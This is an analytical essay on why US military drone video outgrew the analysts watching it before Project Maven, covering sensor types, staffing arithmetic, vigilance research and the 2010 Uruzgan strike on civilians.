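# Drone video overload and the origins of Project Maven

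## How drone video is collected, watched and used

Project Maven, officially the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, is a United States Department of Defense programme that began in April 2017. Its first job was to apply machine learning to video from military drones, which were recording far more than intelligence analysts could watch. By then American drones had been filming Iraq and Afghanistan for well over a decade, and a large organisation had developed to collect and use their video. Crews flew the drones from bases in the United States, analysts in other states watched the video, and units on the ground requested it and acted on it.

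The 27-foot MQ-1 Predator and its bigger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper, are large enough to carry missiles as well as cameras. The Reaper entered service in 2007. The ScanEagle, made by the Boeing subsidiary Insitu, is a small reconnaissance drone that flies low and stays up for many hours. The US Navy has used it since 2005.

### The narrow view and the wide one

Full-motion video is continuous video from an aircraft's camera, usually showing one small area at a time. In *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012), Lance Menthe and colleagues at RAND, a non-profit research institution, reserve the term for video with at least 24 frames a second, roughly the rate at which movement begins to look fluid. The standard cameras on Predator and Reaper drones produced 30 frames a second, in colour by day and in infrared by day or night.

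The weakness of this video is its narrow field of view, which people in the trade call the soda-straw view. A camera has a fixed number of pixels, so the operator can see a large scene coarsely or a small one in detail. According to CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*, a critical study of the drone business, the camera that Predators carried for years produced a frame of 512 by 480 pixels. At five centimetres of ground per pixel, that frame covers about 26 by 24 metres. If the operator zooms out until it spans 250 metres, each pixel covers about half a metre, and a person seen from above takes up only one or two pixels. The journalist Andrew Cockburn, in *Kill Chain*, quotes a veteran who found the view sometimes "no better than looking at Google Earth through a straw". On the mission Cockburn describes, a Predator followed a convoy of three vehicles, and most of the time the operator could keep only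 two of them in a usable picture.

Wide-area motion imagery, by contrast, uses an array of cameras to record a whole town or district at only a few frames per second. The US Army first flew such a system, Constant Hawk, on crewed aircraft in 2006 to help against ambushes and roadside bombs. The Air Force's version is Gorgon Stare, which the Reaper carries in pods. Its first model took two frames a second and covered 4 by 4 kilometres. Lieutenant General Larry James, then the Air Force's intelligence chief, described that area as "an entire village or a small town" in a speech reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine. The second model covers 10 by 10 kilometres, and FlightGlobal reported that it became operational in 2014.

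Covering so much ground takes billions of pixels. At 15 centimetres per pixel, one square kilometre needs more than 44 million and a hundred square kilometres about 4.4 billion, according to *A next-generation system enables persistent surveillance of wide areas*. The camera planned for the second Gorgon Stare had 1.8 billion, according to RAND. Spread evenly over a hundred square kilometres, each pixel would cover a square about 24 centimetres across. The slow frame rate also limits what analysts can see. At two frames a second, a car doing 60 kilometres an hour moves about eight metres between frames. An analyst can follow where it goes, but such imagery is poor at showing fast motion and human behaviour, according to *Adding Context to Full-Motion Video for Improved Surveillance and Situational Awareness*, a Mobility Engineering article by two engineers at a surveillance contractor.

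Gorgon Stare's wide sensor supplements the Reaper's ordinary narrow-view camera, which was to stay on the aircraft. The Air Force later told Congress, in a report that Inside Defense reviewed, that it did not at the time expect the system to spread across the Reaper fleet. On most days, most analysts have worked with video from the narrow view.

### One mission, from camera to archive

The military calls turning raw footage into a report processing, exploitation and dissemination, or PED. Processing makes the footage viewable, exploitation interprets it, and dissemination gets the result to the people who need it. On a live mission all this happens within seconds. *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) reconstructs one such mission from a Pentagon investigation and interviews.

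On the morning of 6 April 2011, insurgents ambushed a Marine platoon on a road in Helmand province. The platoon reported gunfire at 8.20. Marines at its patrol base, 12 miles away, asked for air support, and seven minutes later a Predator was overhead. Its pilot sat at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada with a sensor operator, who controlled the cameras.

According to Cockburn, drone video travels up to a satellite 22,000 miles away, down to a ground station at Ramstein in Germany, and then by fibre-optic cable across western Europe, the Atlantic and the United States to Nevada. The pilot usually sees the scene two seconds late, sometimes five, and commands take as long to travel back, so a separate crew near the runway handles take-off and landing. The radio link also limits how sharp the picture can be. CorpWatch puts the capacity of the first Predator modems at one to three megabits per second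 and that of the Reaper at no more than ten. The drone also sends a code giving its location, which matters mainly after the mission.

The same video went to an analyst at an Air National Guard base in Terre Haute, Indiana. That base belongs to the Distributed Common Ground System, the Air Force's worldwide network of sites for interpreting what its aircraft collect. Any site can take over another's work. The network, led by the 480th Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance Wing, remains the service's main means of analysis, according to Air Combat Command's *Air Force Distributed Common Ground System* (2025). The Christian Science Monitor's *Why America's drone warriors need a yellow Lab named Lily* describes the floor at Langley, Virginia, as a dark, cold room half the size of a football field, where college-age analysts work 12-hour shifts in clusters.

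RAND found that a typical crew for one video feed had three or four people, although the official standard was seven. At least one analyst kept "eyes on", which meant watching the feed without a break. Another communicated with the pilot, the sensor operator and the unit on the ground, and a supervisor oversaw both. Communication was mostly typing, and analysts commonly had a dozen chat rooms open at once, so the analyst watching the video could not do it without looking away.

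The messages are terse. When the Indiana analyst saw muzzle flashes from three figures in a poppy field, one line he typed was "Pers are shooting W", meaning that the people in view were firing west. It went to a mission intelligence coordinator at a base in California, who was responsible for passing important information to the aircrew. The pilot had meanwhile reported the flashes by radio to the Marines at the patrol base, who authorised him to fire at 8.49. The missile killed two Americans whom everyone involved in the decision had mistaken for insurgents.

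RAND describes the written reports that follow the live work as largely a record of exchanges between analysts and the supported unit, often with chat text pasted in. Smithsonian Magazine reports that outside readers first receive an annotated set of the stills or clips that the analysts shared during the chat. A month of data and reports stays on servers at Langley, with copies in a master database and in backups around the country.

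### Who may decide what

The arrangement spreads one act of looking over several places, and the authority to act on it is uneven.

| Person | Usual place | May decide |
|---|---|---|
| Ground commander | With the troops or at their base | What the drone should look at; whether to strike |
| Pilot | A base in the United States | How to fly the aircraft; fires once the ground commander has given authority |
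| Sensor operator | Beside the pilot | Exactly where the camera points and how far it zooms |
| Mission intelligence coordinator | Near the aircrew or at another base | Which chat messages reach the aircrew |
| Analyst | A ground station in another state | What to report from the picture |
| Mission operations commander | The analysts' ground station | Which analysts work on which mission |

Drone crews point the camera where the ground unit asks. In Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020), the geographer Derek Gregory uses the Army's own investigation to trace one such request during a Special Forces operation in Uruzgan province in February 2010, which Cockburn also recounts. A gunship crew had found vehicles whose passengers appeared on its infrared sensors only as hot spots. The gunship's commander asked whether the Predator overhead could take a look, the ground force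 commander agreed, and an air controller on the ground, the only man in the party who spoke to the aircraft, relayed the order. Analysts can also make requests. A former sensor operator told Coffee or Die Magazine that they would ask the crew to zoom in, widen the shot or follow a particular moped.

The ground commander decides whether to use force. The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error* explains that in Uruzgan, the rules first required him to make a "positive identification" that the people in view carried weapons and posed an imminent threat. His evidence came from the Predator crew in Nevada and video analysts at Hurlburt Field in Florida, neither of whom could order the use of force.

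Analysts can raise concerns about a strike but cannot stop it. Jennifer Hollock (2017), writing as an Air Force major in *Flexibility Versus Expertise*, says that before a drone fires, analysts must tell the pilot of any risk to civilians and any possible breach of the laws of war. In Helmand, however, the analysts told investigators that they were trained not to intervene when American troops were in danger, unless they saw women and children or signs of a war crime. The Marine battalion in charge had recently changed its procedures to prevent "delay of missions by injection of comments" from analysts. It had a reason to do so, since each additional person commenting can delay help to people under fire. But the Indiana analyst could not hear the radio traffic and did not know that a strike was close, so it is hard to see his presence as an effective check on the decision. RAND noted that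 the Air Force was experimenting with letting analysts listen in.

### Live watching and the archive

People watch drone video as it arrives and also study it later. Those who run imagery analysis have long treated these as separate tasks. In a 1999 briefing, the National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA) distinguished real-time viewing, which gives an answer immediately or within seconds, from "follow-on exploitation", the extraction of useful information afterwards.

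The pace of live watching varies widely. Hollock describes missions on which a drone circles one place for an entire shift and nothing significant happens. The aim is to establish the place's "pattern of life", the ordinary comings and goings against which a change would stand out. On other missions, the analyst must keep up with a firefight or the pursuit of a wanted man. Live watching also helps troops. An Air Force lieutenant quoted by CorpWatch gave the example of warning soldiers about three men on the far side of a wall.

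Later review of recorded video starts from a known event. Suppose a bomb goes off beside a road at noon, and a wide-area camera has been recording the district since dawn. An analyst finds the spot in the imagery and runs the recording backwards until someone appears there, digging. The analyst can then trace that person back to the car they arrived in and the house it left, or forward to wherever they went next. Nobody knew these places mattered when the camera recorded them. Full-motion video allows this only if the camera's narrow field of view happened to cover the right stretch of road.

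The archive can also show what did not happen, such as a market staying empty on a market day. RAND calls learning from such absences "negative" exploitation. Incident reports mostly cover things that occurred or that somebody expected to occur, so the video is the only record of these absences.

When there are too few analysts, work on the archive is dropped first. Someone has to watch a live feed for as long as the aircraft flies, because the unit on the ground may be under fire, while archived video can be studied later. Hollock explains that supervisors must satisfy the highest-priority missions first, and they move people to do so. When the vehicles in Uruzgan began to look like a target, the mission operations commander at Hurlburt "started beefing up the crew", according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. Adding new analysts takes time. According to Hollock, each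 needs 44 weeks of training to be certified for full-motion video, and most of that training is on still images. Commanders also don't complain when the archive is neglected, because they don't know which bomb-makers they might have found in it.

Poor archiving made it easier to neglect old footage. In 2012, according to RAND, the ground stations generally released only their written reports to outsiders, while analysts within the network exchanged video by email or file transfer. Old footage is of little use unless an analyst can find every recording of a given road, which requires location data for each recording. In a March 2013 Pentagon test that collected a week of data from 80 surveillance aircraft, only two in three aircraft supplied any location data, according to CorpWatch.

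Spak (2010) reported in the news digest *Military Can't Keep Up With Drone Intel* that people watched all of the previous year's drone footage live for threats to troops, but had analysed only a small fraction of the stored video for the longer-term movements of insurgents.

The wide-area sensor Gorgon Stare recorded 16 square kilometres, and the full picture was too large to send to the ground stations in real time. The Air Force therefore planned to send them ten or more small cut-outs, each about as wide as one Predator view. Even if each cut-out covered a thousand square metres, ten of them would show less than a thousandth of the recorded area. Small teams in the war zone were to work on the rest. When RAND published its study, the Air Force had not yet decided how many analysts to assign to the cut-outs or to the whole image.

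## How footage outgrew the people who watched it

Air Force drones transmitted 4,806 hours of video in 2001 and 327,384 hours in 2011, 68 times as much. Both figures come from a December 2012 USA Today story, excerpted in Media Confidential's *Military Turns to ESPN to Help Analyze Drone Footage* (2012). The Verge's *US Air Force looks to ESPN for tips on analyzing drone footage* (2012) uses the same story, so it doesn't independently confirm them. Other totals from those years seem to conflict with these, mostly because later writers gave the wrong year for them.

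### What the published totals count

The best known of the other figures is "24 years' worth" of video. According to Democracy Now!'s *US Overwhelmed by Air Force Drone Intelligence* (2010), the New York Times reported in January 2010 that Air Force drones had collected nearly three times as much video over Afghanistan and Iraq in the previous year as in 2007, and that watching it all would take 24 years. The previous year was 2009, and the trade news site Defense Industry Daily also gives that date, so accounts that give 2008 are probably off by a year.

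A Predator sends one video feed, so its flying hours are a rough ceiling on its video and a check on the video totals. Air Combat Command told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Predators flew 63,186 hours in 2007. If the 2009 video total was nearly three times that of 2007, the 2007 total was a little over 70,000 hours, and the newly arrived Reaper could account for the difference. The command's 2001 figure of 4,380 hours is less convincing, because it is exactly 12 hours a day for 365 days and looks like an estimate.

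RAND's 2012 study gives "more than 10,000 hours" of footage a month as the current rate for Afghanistan and Iraq, but its footnote cites a newspaper article from 16 March 2009, so the figure was three years old when RAND published it. In April 2012 James, the Air Force's intelligence chief, spoke of more than a thousand hours a day, about three times as much, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Insatiable Desire for ISR*.

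A year has 8,760 hours, so dividing each annual total by 8,760 gives the number of cameras that would produce that much footage by filming nonstop.

| Period | Published figure | Hours a year | Feeds running without pause | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4,806 hours of drone video | 4,806 | 0.5 | Media Confidential |
| 2007 | 63,186 Predator flying hours | 63,186 | 7 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
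| Early 2009 | More than 10,000 hours a month | 120,000 | 14 | RAND |
| 2009 | 24 years' worth | 210,000 | 24 | Democracy Now! |
| 2011 | 327,384 hours of drone video | 327,384 | 37 | Media Confidential |
| April 2012 | More than 1,000 hours a day | 365,000 | 42 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |

In this order the totals rise steadily, but they differ in scope. The 2009 total covers only two countries, while James was speaking of all the Air Force's reconnaissance aircraft, including some with crews aboard.

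The 2011 total also fits the flying records. Predators and Reapers passed their first million flying hours in April 2011 and their second in October 2013, according to the U.S. Air Force's *RPAs Part I*. That is about 400,000 hours a year. The next two million took until early 2019, or about 370,000 hours a year, according to Air University's *MQ-1B, MQ-9 flight hours hit 4 million*. Annual flying hours had therefore levelled off some years before Project Maven began.

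Some published figures are unreliable. In AFCEA's *Did the U.S. Military Get Mired in Big Data?*, an Air Force brigadier general puts the service's output of full-motion video at more than a billion hours a year, which would take about 114,000 cameras filming continuously. A billion seconds would be close to the truth, since 327,384 hours is about 1.2 billion seconds, but a mix-up of units is only a guess. DefenceTalk's *Rise of the Drones* puts the daily load at almost 1,500 hours of video. James used the same number for the daily flying hours of all reconnaissance aircraft, so someone may have confused flight hours with hours of video.

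### Staffing one feed, and then the fleet

The Air Force plans its drone operations in combat air patrols. Each patrol is one place in the sky that several aircraft take turns filling, so that a camera is available there at all hours. According to RAND, a patrol at full strength needs 192 people. Forty-nine fly the mission or support those who do, 59 launch, land and maintain the aircraft near the war zone, and 84 work on processing, exploitation and dissemination. Thirty of the 84 are video analysts, and most of the others work on intercepted signals or maintain equipment.

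Thirty analysts fill the official crew's seven seats around the clock, or about 4.3 people per seat. Allowing for leave, illness and shift changes, each analyst spends an average of 39 hours a week at the screen. Ground stations usually filled three or four seats, which at the same ratio requires about 15 analysts per feed. General James Cartwright, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave a figure between these two when he told a conference in November 2010 that he needed 19 analysts for one Predator, according to The Washington Times (2010).

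The table below applies these ratios to the 37.4 feeds of 2011. The last two rows also include later study of the recordings, under two assumptions about how long it takes. In the first, one analyst watches every recorded hour once at normal speed. In the second, each recorded hour takes three hours of work, to allow for pausing, rewinding and writing up.

| Work | Analysts for one round-the-clock feed | Analysts for 37.4 feeds |
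|---|---|---|
| One person watching live | 4.3 | 160 |
| Live crew of usual size (3.5 seats) | 15 | 560 |
| Live crew of official size (7 seats) | 30 | 1,120 |
| Usual live crew, plus one later viewing | 19 | 720 |
| Usual live crew, plus three hours' study per hour | 28 | 1,040 |

The Air Force estimated that about 4,750 people were assigned to this work for its drones in the 2011 fiscal year. If the proportions matched those of RAND's model patrol, some 1,700 of them were video analysts. The true number was probably lower, because many crews ran at half their official size. The need was also higher than an annual average suggests, because a crew has to be ready for every patrol. Popular Science's *Can Technology Save the Military From a Data Deluge?* reported more than 50 Predators and Reapers in the air at once. Fifty patrols with crews of the official size would need 1,500 video analysts.

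The Air Force had roughly enough people to watch its ordinary cameras live. Studying the recordings as well would have taken another 160 to 480 people, which was within the range of what the service was already planning. Its goal had been 50 patrols by 2013, and a Pentagon review raised it to 65. At official crew sizes, those 15 extra patrols alone required 450 more video analysts.

### The backlog as a queue

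Suppose *a* hours of footage arrive each year and analysts can study *w* hours. If *a* is larger than *w*, the backlog after *t* years is (*a* − *w*) × *t*. If 327,384 hours arrive each year and analysts can study 300,000, the backlog grows by 27,384 hours a year without levelling off and passes 250,000 hours in the tenth year. Even when the two rates are equal on average, a backlog tends to grow, because analysts who run out of footage in a quiet week cannot save the spare time for a busy one.

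In this case *a* was also rising, as the hours of video grew by an average of about 53 per cent a year between 2001 and 2011. A workforce that exactly matched the load one year would have been a third too small the next.

Watching such a queue in order would make little sense, because analysts would reach footage of a bomb-maker's house, for example, long after the bomb-maker had moved. According to DefenceTalk, military archives held 24 million minutes (400,000 hours) of footage. An analyst who watches for 39 hours a week gets through about 2,000 hours a year, so 200 analysts would need a year to watch the archive once. During that year, the drones would add most of another archive.

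Analysts therefore pulled out only the recordings that bore on a known event and abandoned the rest. The archive's 400,000 hours is less than two years' filming at the 2009 rate, which suggests that the military did not keep all its footage. Alternatively, the count may have covered only some of the servers. Air Force Secretary Michael Donley lamented that analysts would need "years" to get through the drone imagery, according to Reason's *U.S. Can't Process All the Drone Data It Collects*. That would be true if the filming stopped, but analysts will never finish while footage arrives faster than they can study it.

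The backlog of footage did not discourage new requests the way a long line often does. The ground commanders who asked for drones received live video and did not have to wait for anyone to study the archive. Cartwright said that General David Petraeus, who commanded coalition forces in Afghanistan, was reporting an 800 per cent shortfall in surveillance aircraft and sensors.

The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Performance Audit of Department of Defense Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance* (2012) questioned such shortfalls, arguing that a count of unmet requests reveals little because commanders "will always want eyes on as many targets as possible". The Army had tried to work out what a unit actually needed. It concluded that an average deployed brigade required three sensors watching particular targets at all hours, another for six hours a day to cover operations,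 and round-the-clock surveillance of 100 to 1,600 square kilometres, which no single narrow-view camera could cover.

### How wide-area sensors multiplied the load

Until 2011, each patrol produced one view, so the number of patrols was a fair measure of the amount of video. That changed with Gorgon Stare, whose first version could send at least ten cut-outs from one aircraft. The camera planned for the second version could send 65. RAND counted each cut-out as one view and projected that the total would rise from fewer than 60 to nearly 4,000 by 2015.

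RAND then multiplied 3,900 views by 30 analysts and got 117,000 people, about a third of the active-duty Air Force. It called this a "fictitious 'scare number'" because using the actual crew sizes at ground stations would cut it by about half, and because nobody had established that a cut-out from a wide-area image needs the same crew as a Predator feed. Cartwright's forecast at the 2010 conference seems to rest on similar arithmetic. He said one Predator with next-generation sensors would need 2,000 analysts, and 65 views with 30 analysts each comes to 1,950.

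The caveats had been dropped by March 2012, when James cited a RAND study as finding that the Air Force would need more than 100,000 analysts by 2016, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He concluded that "we have to let the machine do all that".

The projection of 4,000 views also depended on about 60 patrols carrying the new camera, at 65 views each. By the time it reported to Congress, the Air Force no longer expected that many patrols to carry it, so the projection is poor evidence of what analysts faced in 2017.

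Forecasts in "years of video" are even harder to use. Defense Industry Daily reported that new drones were expected to produce 30 times as much information in 2011 as in 2009. The ACLU's *Report Details Government's Ability to Analyze Massive Aerial Surveillance Video Streams* turned this into 720 years' worth of video. The drones transmitted about 37 years' worth in 2011. The amount of information and the length of video are different measures, since a sensor with more pixels produces more information without filming for longer.

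Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a similar conversion by James, who said that Gorgon Stare and another wide-area system, Blue Devil, generated 53 terabytes a day, equivalent to "12 years of video". That implies about 1.1 megabits per second, the quality of an early Predator feed. In the same talk he equated six petabytes with 80 years of high-definition video, which implies 19 megabits per second. At that rate, 53 terabytes would be eight and a half months of video. Both durations are conversions from data volume, not time spent filming. A wide-area sensor that flies for a day records one day of footage, but analysts cannot keep up with it because there are too many places in the picture where something could be happening.

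### Deptula's warning

Lieutenant General David Deptula, James's predecessor as Air Force intelligence chief, predicted that the military would soon be "swimming in sensors and drowning in data", a phrase that came to stand for the whole problem. Writers usually date the remark to 2010, when it appeared in the January issue of National Defense magazine, but PJ Media's *The Cornucopia* had already quoted it from the magazine on 16 December 2009.

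The magazine's article already had the main elements of the later argument. New equipment on the Reaper would raise the number of video feeds from 39 to more than 3,000, and the Air Force did not plan to add analysts to handle the increase. One official said he could get money more easily than people. Nextgov's *Sensory overload* (2010) reported a related worry from a speaker named Cole, who compared the data to a flood and the troops processing it to the levees.

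Deptula was making a forecast, and those who later said it had come true did not always have independent evidence. Air Force Magazine's *Will the Air Force Drown in Data?* (2012) said the prediction "is being borne out" and printed RAND's two growth charts beside it. The credit line under the charts names Deptula as a source, and the steep part of the curve for camera views was still a projection. After leaving the Air Force, Deptula repeated the warning as chief executive of Mav6, a company with an $86.2 million Air Force contract to build an airship that would process its own surveillance data on board. Still, the hours of video had grown about as fast as he feared, but the claim they would overwhelm analysts relied heavily on wide-area sensors that were only starting to arrive.

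### Whether most of it went unseen

Eight months after Project Maven began, Gregory Allen (2017) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that most of the sensor data "just disappears" because nobody ever looks at it. He added that a team working around the clock could use only a fraction of what one drone collected. He gave no source for either statement.

Whether Allen was right depends on what counts as sensor data. He wrote that a single drone produced many terabytes a day, but at CorpWatch's figure of ten megabits per second, a Reaper's radio link could carry only about a tenth of a terabyte in 24 hours. He must therefore have meant the raw data on the aircraft, or included sensors other than the ordinary video camera. If so, he is almost certainly right. With Gorgon Stare, for example, the small teams in the war zone could not have looked closely at most of the imagery outside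 the cut-outs, even if they worked without rest.

The evidence suggests, however, that analysts watched nearly all of the Air Force's narrow-view video at least once, although the neglect of the recordings was a serious loss. RAND stated in 2012 that analysts "currently must observe all of the motion imagery collected", which agrees with Spak's report. Cartwright complained that they watched too much of it. He called the work "Death TV" and "a waste of manpower", with an analyst staring for hours in the hope of seeing one target.

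Percentages that seem to support Allen often measure something else. Noah Shachtman of the Brookings Institution told The Washington Times that 90 per cent of footage would be useless and that nobody could know in advance which 10 per cent mattered. According to Popular Science, Deptula thought 95 per cent of the data was not useful. Both figures estimate how much of the material was useful, but a person has to watch an uneventful hour to find out that it was uneventful. RAND's *How Do We Deal with a Flood of Data?* (2014) gives a figure of "as little as 5 percent", but it concerns the Navy's data from many kinds of sensors.

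Allen's claim is hardest to test for the other services' drones, because the Air Force's totals leave out what those drones recorded. Project Maven was to start with video from the small ScanEagle and the Army's Gray Eagle as well as the Reaper. According to the House committee, the Pentagon owned 167 unmanned aircraft in 2002 and more than 7,500 in 2012.

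## What people miss when they watch video

People who watch drone video live miss much of what is in it. NIMA's 1999 briefing cited recent British studies in which live viewers extracted only 30 per cent of the available intelligence. The figure appears on a slide headed *Motion Imagery Has Significant Post-Real-Time Value*.

NIMA did not name the studies or describe the viewers, the footage or the method. The most likely baseline for the 30 per cent is what analysts found when they reviewed the same recordings later at their own pace. If so, the percentage depends on how long they spent, because more rewinding turns up more detail that the live viewers missed. NIMA was also using the figure to argue for better video analysis systems, so it had a reason to choose a striking one. The figure is rough evidence that live viewers miss a lot, and psychologists have better evidence on why.

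### Long watches and rare targets

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of keeping watch for long periods in 1948. In his clock test, volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps, one a second. They had to respond when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance, and they caught fewer of these jumps as the test went on. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on it.

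The decline in vigilance usually sets in within 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it comes in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, a paper on detecting the decline from brain recordings. It comes sooner in harder tasks and is larger when signals are brief. The review *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a 15 per cent fall in detection over half an hour of a monotonous task. A viewer who at first caught 80 events in 100 would then catch 68 if the 15 per cent is a share of the starting rate, or 65 if it means percentage points.

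People also miss more when there is little to find. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When half the images contained a target, volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets. When only one image in a hundred did, they missed 30 per cent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. (This 30 per cent is a share missed, while NIMA's is a share found.)

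Psychologists analyse both effects with signal detection theory. In this theory, each look at a scene gives the viewer some evidence that a target is there. Sensitivity is how well that evidence separates targets from clutter, and the criterion is how much evidence the viewer needs before reporting a target. Viewers miss more targets if their sensitivity falls or their criterion rises.

A high criterion can be reasonable. If *p* is the share of images that contain a target, and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, viewers make the fewest mistakes by reporting a target only when the evidence is at least (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to come from a target as from clutter. That ratio is 1 when half the images contain a target and 99 when one in a hundred does. In a war, a miss may do far more harm than a false alarm, which would justify a lower criterion, but viewers who almost never find a target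 tend to demand more evidence before reporting one.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the low-prevalence effect comes from a shift in criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect as such a shift. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 60 people and attributes most of the misses to drifting attention.

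Training does not remove the problem. Radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that helped, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, was inserting bursts of images in which targets were common and telling people how they had done. This also produced more false alarms.

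Drone analysts watch for much longer than Mackworth's volunteers. In 2017 Lieutenant General John Shanahan, a director of defense intelligence at the Pentagon, described analysts "staring at screens" for 6 to 11 hours at a time, according to AIwire's *Algorithms at War*. If the decline takes 35 minutes, it is complete within the first tenth of a six-hour session. Targets are also rare, and a drone can circle one place for a whole shift without recording anything significant.

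These experiments don't establish an analyst's miss rate, though. The subjects were volunteers, radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, none of them working in a crew with a unit on the ground asking questions. The tasks differ too. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a baggage image stays on the screen until the screener moves on, while the signals in vigilance experiments vanish. Live drone video is more like a vigilance experiment, because a man who steps behind a wall disappears from view. An analyst can rewatch a recording, which is one reason to believe NIMA's general point, though not necessarily its number.

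Watching video can also make people report things that are not there. CorpWatch cites a 1960s study by Pierre Sprey at Grumman Aerospace, which found that observers watching aerial video identified up to five times as many false objects as observers using the naked eye.

### Uruzgan, February 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, helicopters landed a 12-man Special Forces team and about 50 Afghan police and soldiers at the village of Khod to look for a bomb factory. They could not begin searching until 6.15. While they waited, they picked up radio messages calling Taliban fighters together for an attack.

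Shortly before five, the gunship crew overhead found vehicles five or six kilometres away. The team's air controller immediately called them "bad". At 5.12, three minutes after the Predator crew first saw one of them, he radioed that the vehicles and everyone associated with them had to be destroyed. These details come from Major General Timothy McHale's investigation for the American command, which Gregory quotes at length in his essays on Geographical Imaginations.

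The two SUVs and the pickup were carrying more than 30 civilians. According to The Week, they included shopkeepers going to Kabul for supplies, students returning to school and people who needed a doctor. They had agreed to meet before dawn because the drive was long.

*Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) reports that Americans watched the vehicles for more than four hours. The Predator crew watched from Nevada. *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) reports that the lead analyst, in Florida, was a civilian employee of the contractor SAIC who oversaw six enlisted analysts, one of them her husband. Special Forces headquarters at Kandahar and Bagram had the video on large screens. Neither the captain commanding the troops at Khod nor the crews of the two helicopters that eventually fired could see it. They depended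 on what the Predator's pilot told the air controller by radio, and he did not pass on everything the analysts typed.

| Time | What the analysts typed | What the pilot radioed |
|---|---|---|
| 5.34 | A possible weapon on a man in the pickup | A possible weapon, "possible rifle" |
| 5.36 | At least one child near an SUV | Nothing yet |
| 5.38 | Two children at the SUV | A possible rifle and "two possible children" |
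| 7.10 | The vehicles seem to be "evading the area" and are too far from the troops to be flanking them | Nothing about this assessment |
| 7.38 | 21 men of military age, no women, two possible children | The same, and "early teens" when asked about ages |

The Predator crew passed on the report of a weapon within moments but questioned the report of a child. When the mission intelligence coordinator read out the message about the child, the sensor operator swore and said, "I don't think they have kids out at this hour." The pilot asked why the analysts had not written "possible" child, and then added the word himself. A sergeant at Bagram later told investigators that every such report had described a "possible" child, but the word does not appear in the early messages about children that he read into the record, according to Geographical Imaginations.

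The video wasn't clear enough to show whether the people were carrying rifles or whether children were among them. On the military's scale of video quality, an analyst needs video rated 8 to tell a man from a woman or child and 8.5 to follow someone firing an assault rifle, according to CorpWatch. The cameras on the first Predators rated 5, and only newer Reapers and some crewed aircraft carried cameras that came close to 8. The crew needed less evidence to decide they saw a rifle than to decide they saw a child, which signal detection theory calls having a lower criterion for rifles.

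They interpreted almost everything else to fit the same belief. The infrared picture showed cold spots on the passengers' chests, which the pilot took as a sign of weapons hidden under their clothes. The analysts typed that a man was helping a child into an SUV. A minute later, at 5.41, the pilot and the sensor operator saw what looked like a scuffle, and the pilot reported a "potential use of human shields" without asking the analysts. When the travellers stopped for the dawn prayer, the coordinator said they were "gonna do something nefarious".

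Shortly before seven, two American jets roared overhead and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The lead analyst, who was also tracking them on a digital map, typed that they were leaving. The coordinator replied that it was too soon to tell and that they might be flanking. The pilot later told McHale's team that he considered flanking "the most conservative call" because it was the safest assumption for the troops.

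By about eight, the headquarters at Kandahar had called in its military lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan. He watched the same video and saw no hostile act or intent. He also reasoned that if analysts could recognise a child in such a poor picture, the child must be quite young. His commander decided to have helicopters stop the vehicles so troops could search them. The captain at Khod never heard of this plan. He had received new intercepts about fighters joining up and believed the enemy was surrounding him. A little before nine he ordered the strike, and missiles hit the first and third vehicles. According to McHale's team, the vehicles were about 15 kilometres from Khod by then, almost three times as far as when the gunship crew found them.

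At 9.15, the Predator crew noticed survivors in brightly coloured clothes waving at the helicopters. "Women and children," the coordinator said. One of the Americans recalled that the analysts had reported 21 males and no females, and another suggested that the women had stayed in the vehicles at every stop. But a woman who survived said both men and women had got out to pray. If so, the women had been in view, and everyone watching either overlooked them or took them for men.

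The strike killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). The Week reported an American count of 15 or 16 dead, all men. Village elders counted 23 dead, including two boys aged three and four.

### Overload or expectation

McHale blamed the Predator crew for inaccurate reporting and the command posts for failing to analyse what they had. According to the command's summary, the crew "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more. He also accepted McHale's advice to drop the term "military-age male", which McHale thought had come to imply hostility.

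Nearly a year later, Air Force and Army officials described information overload as an underlying cause of the deaths, according to *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* (Shanker and Richtel, 2011). The crew had to monitor the video while taking part in dozens of instant-message and radio exchanges with analysts and troops. ClearanceJobs (2011) quotes a military explanation that the deaths could have been avoided "if we had just slowed things down and thought deliberately".

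Overload does not explain the most important mistakes very well. The crew read the reports of children aloud, argued about them and demanded a still image as proof, whereas an overloaded crew would probably have left messages unread. The coordinator also answered the analysts' message about the vehicles leaving. One of the analysts told McHale that the crew's "desire to engage targets" got in the way of their assessments. In its first statement on McHale's report, the US Air Force (2010) listed problems of communication, information exchange, experience and decision-making, but not overload.

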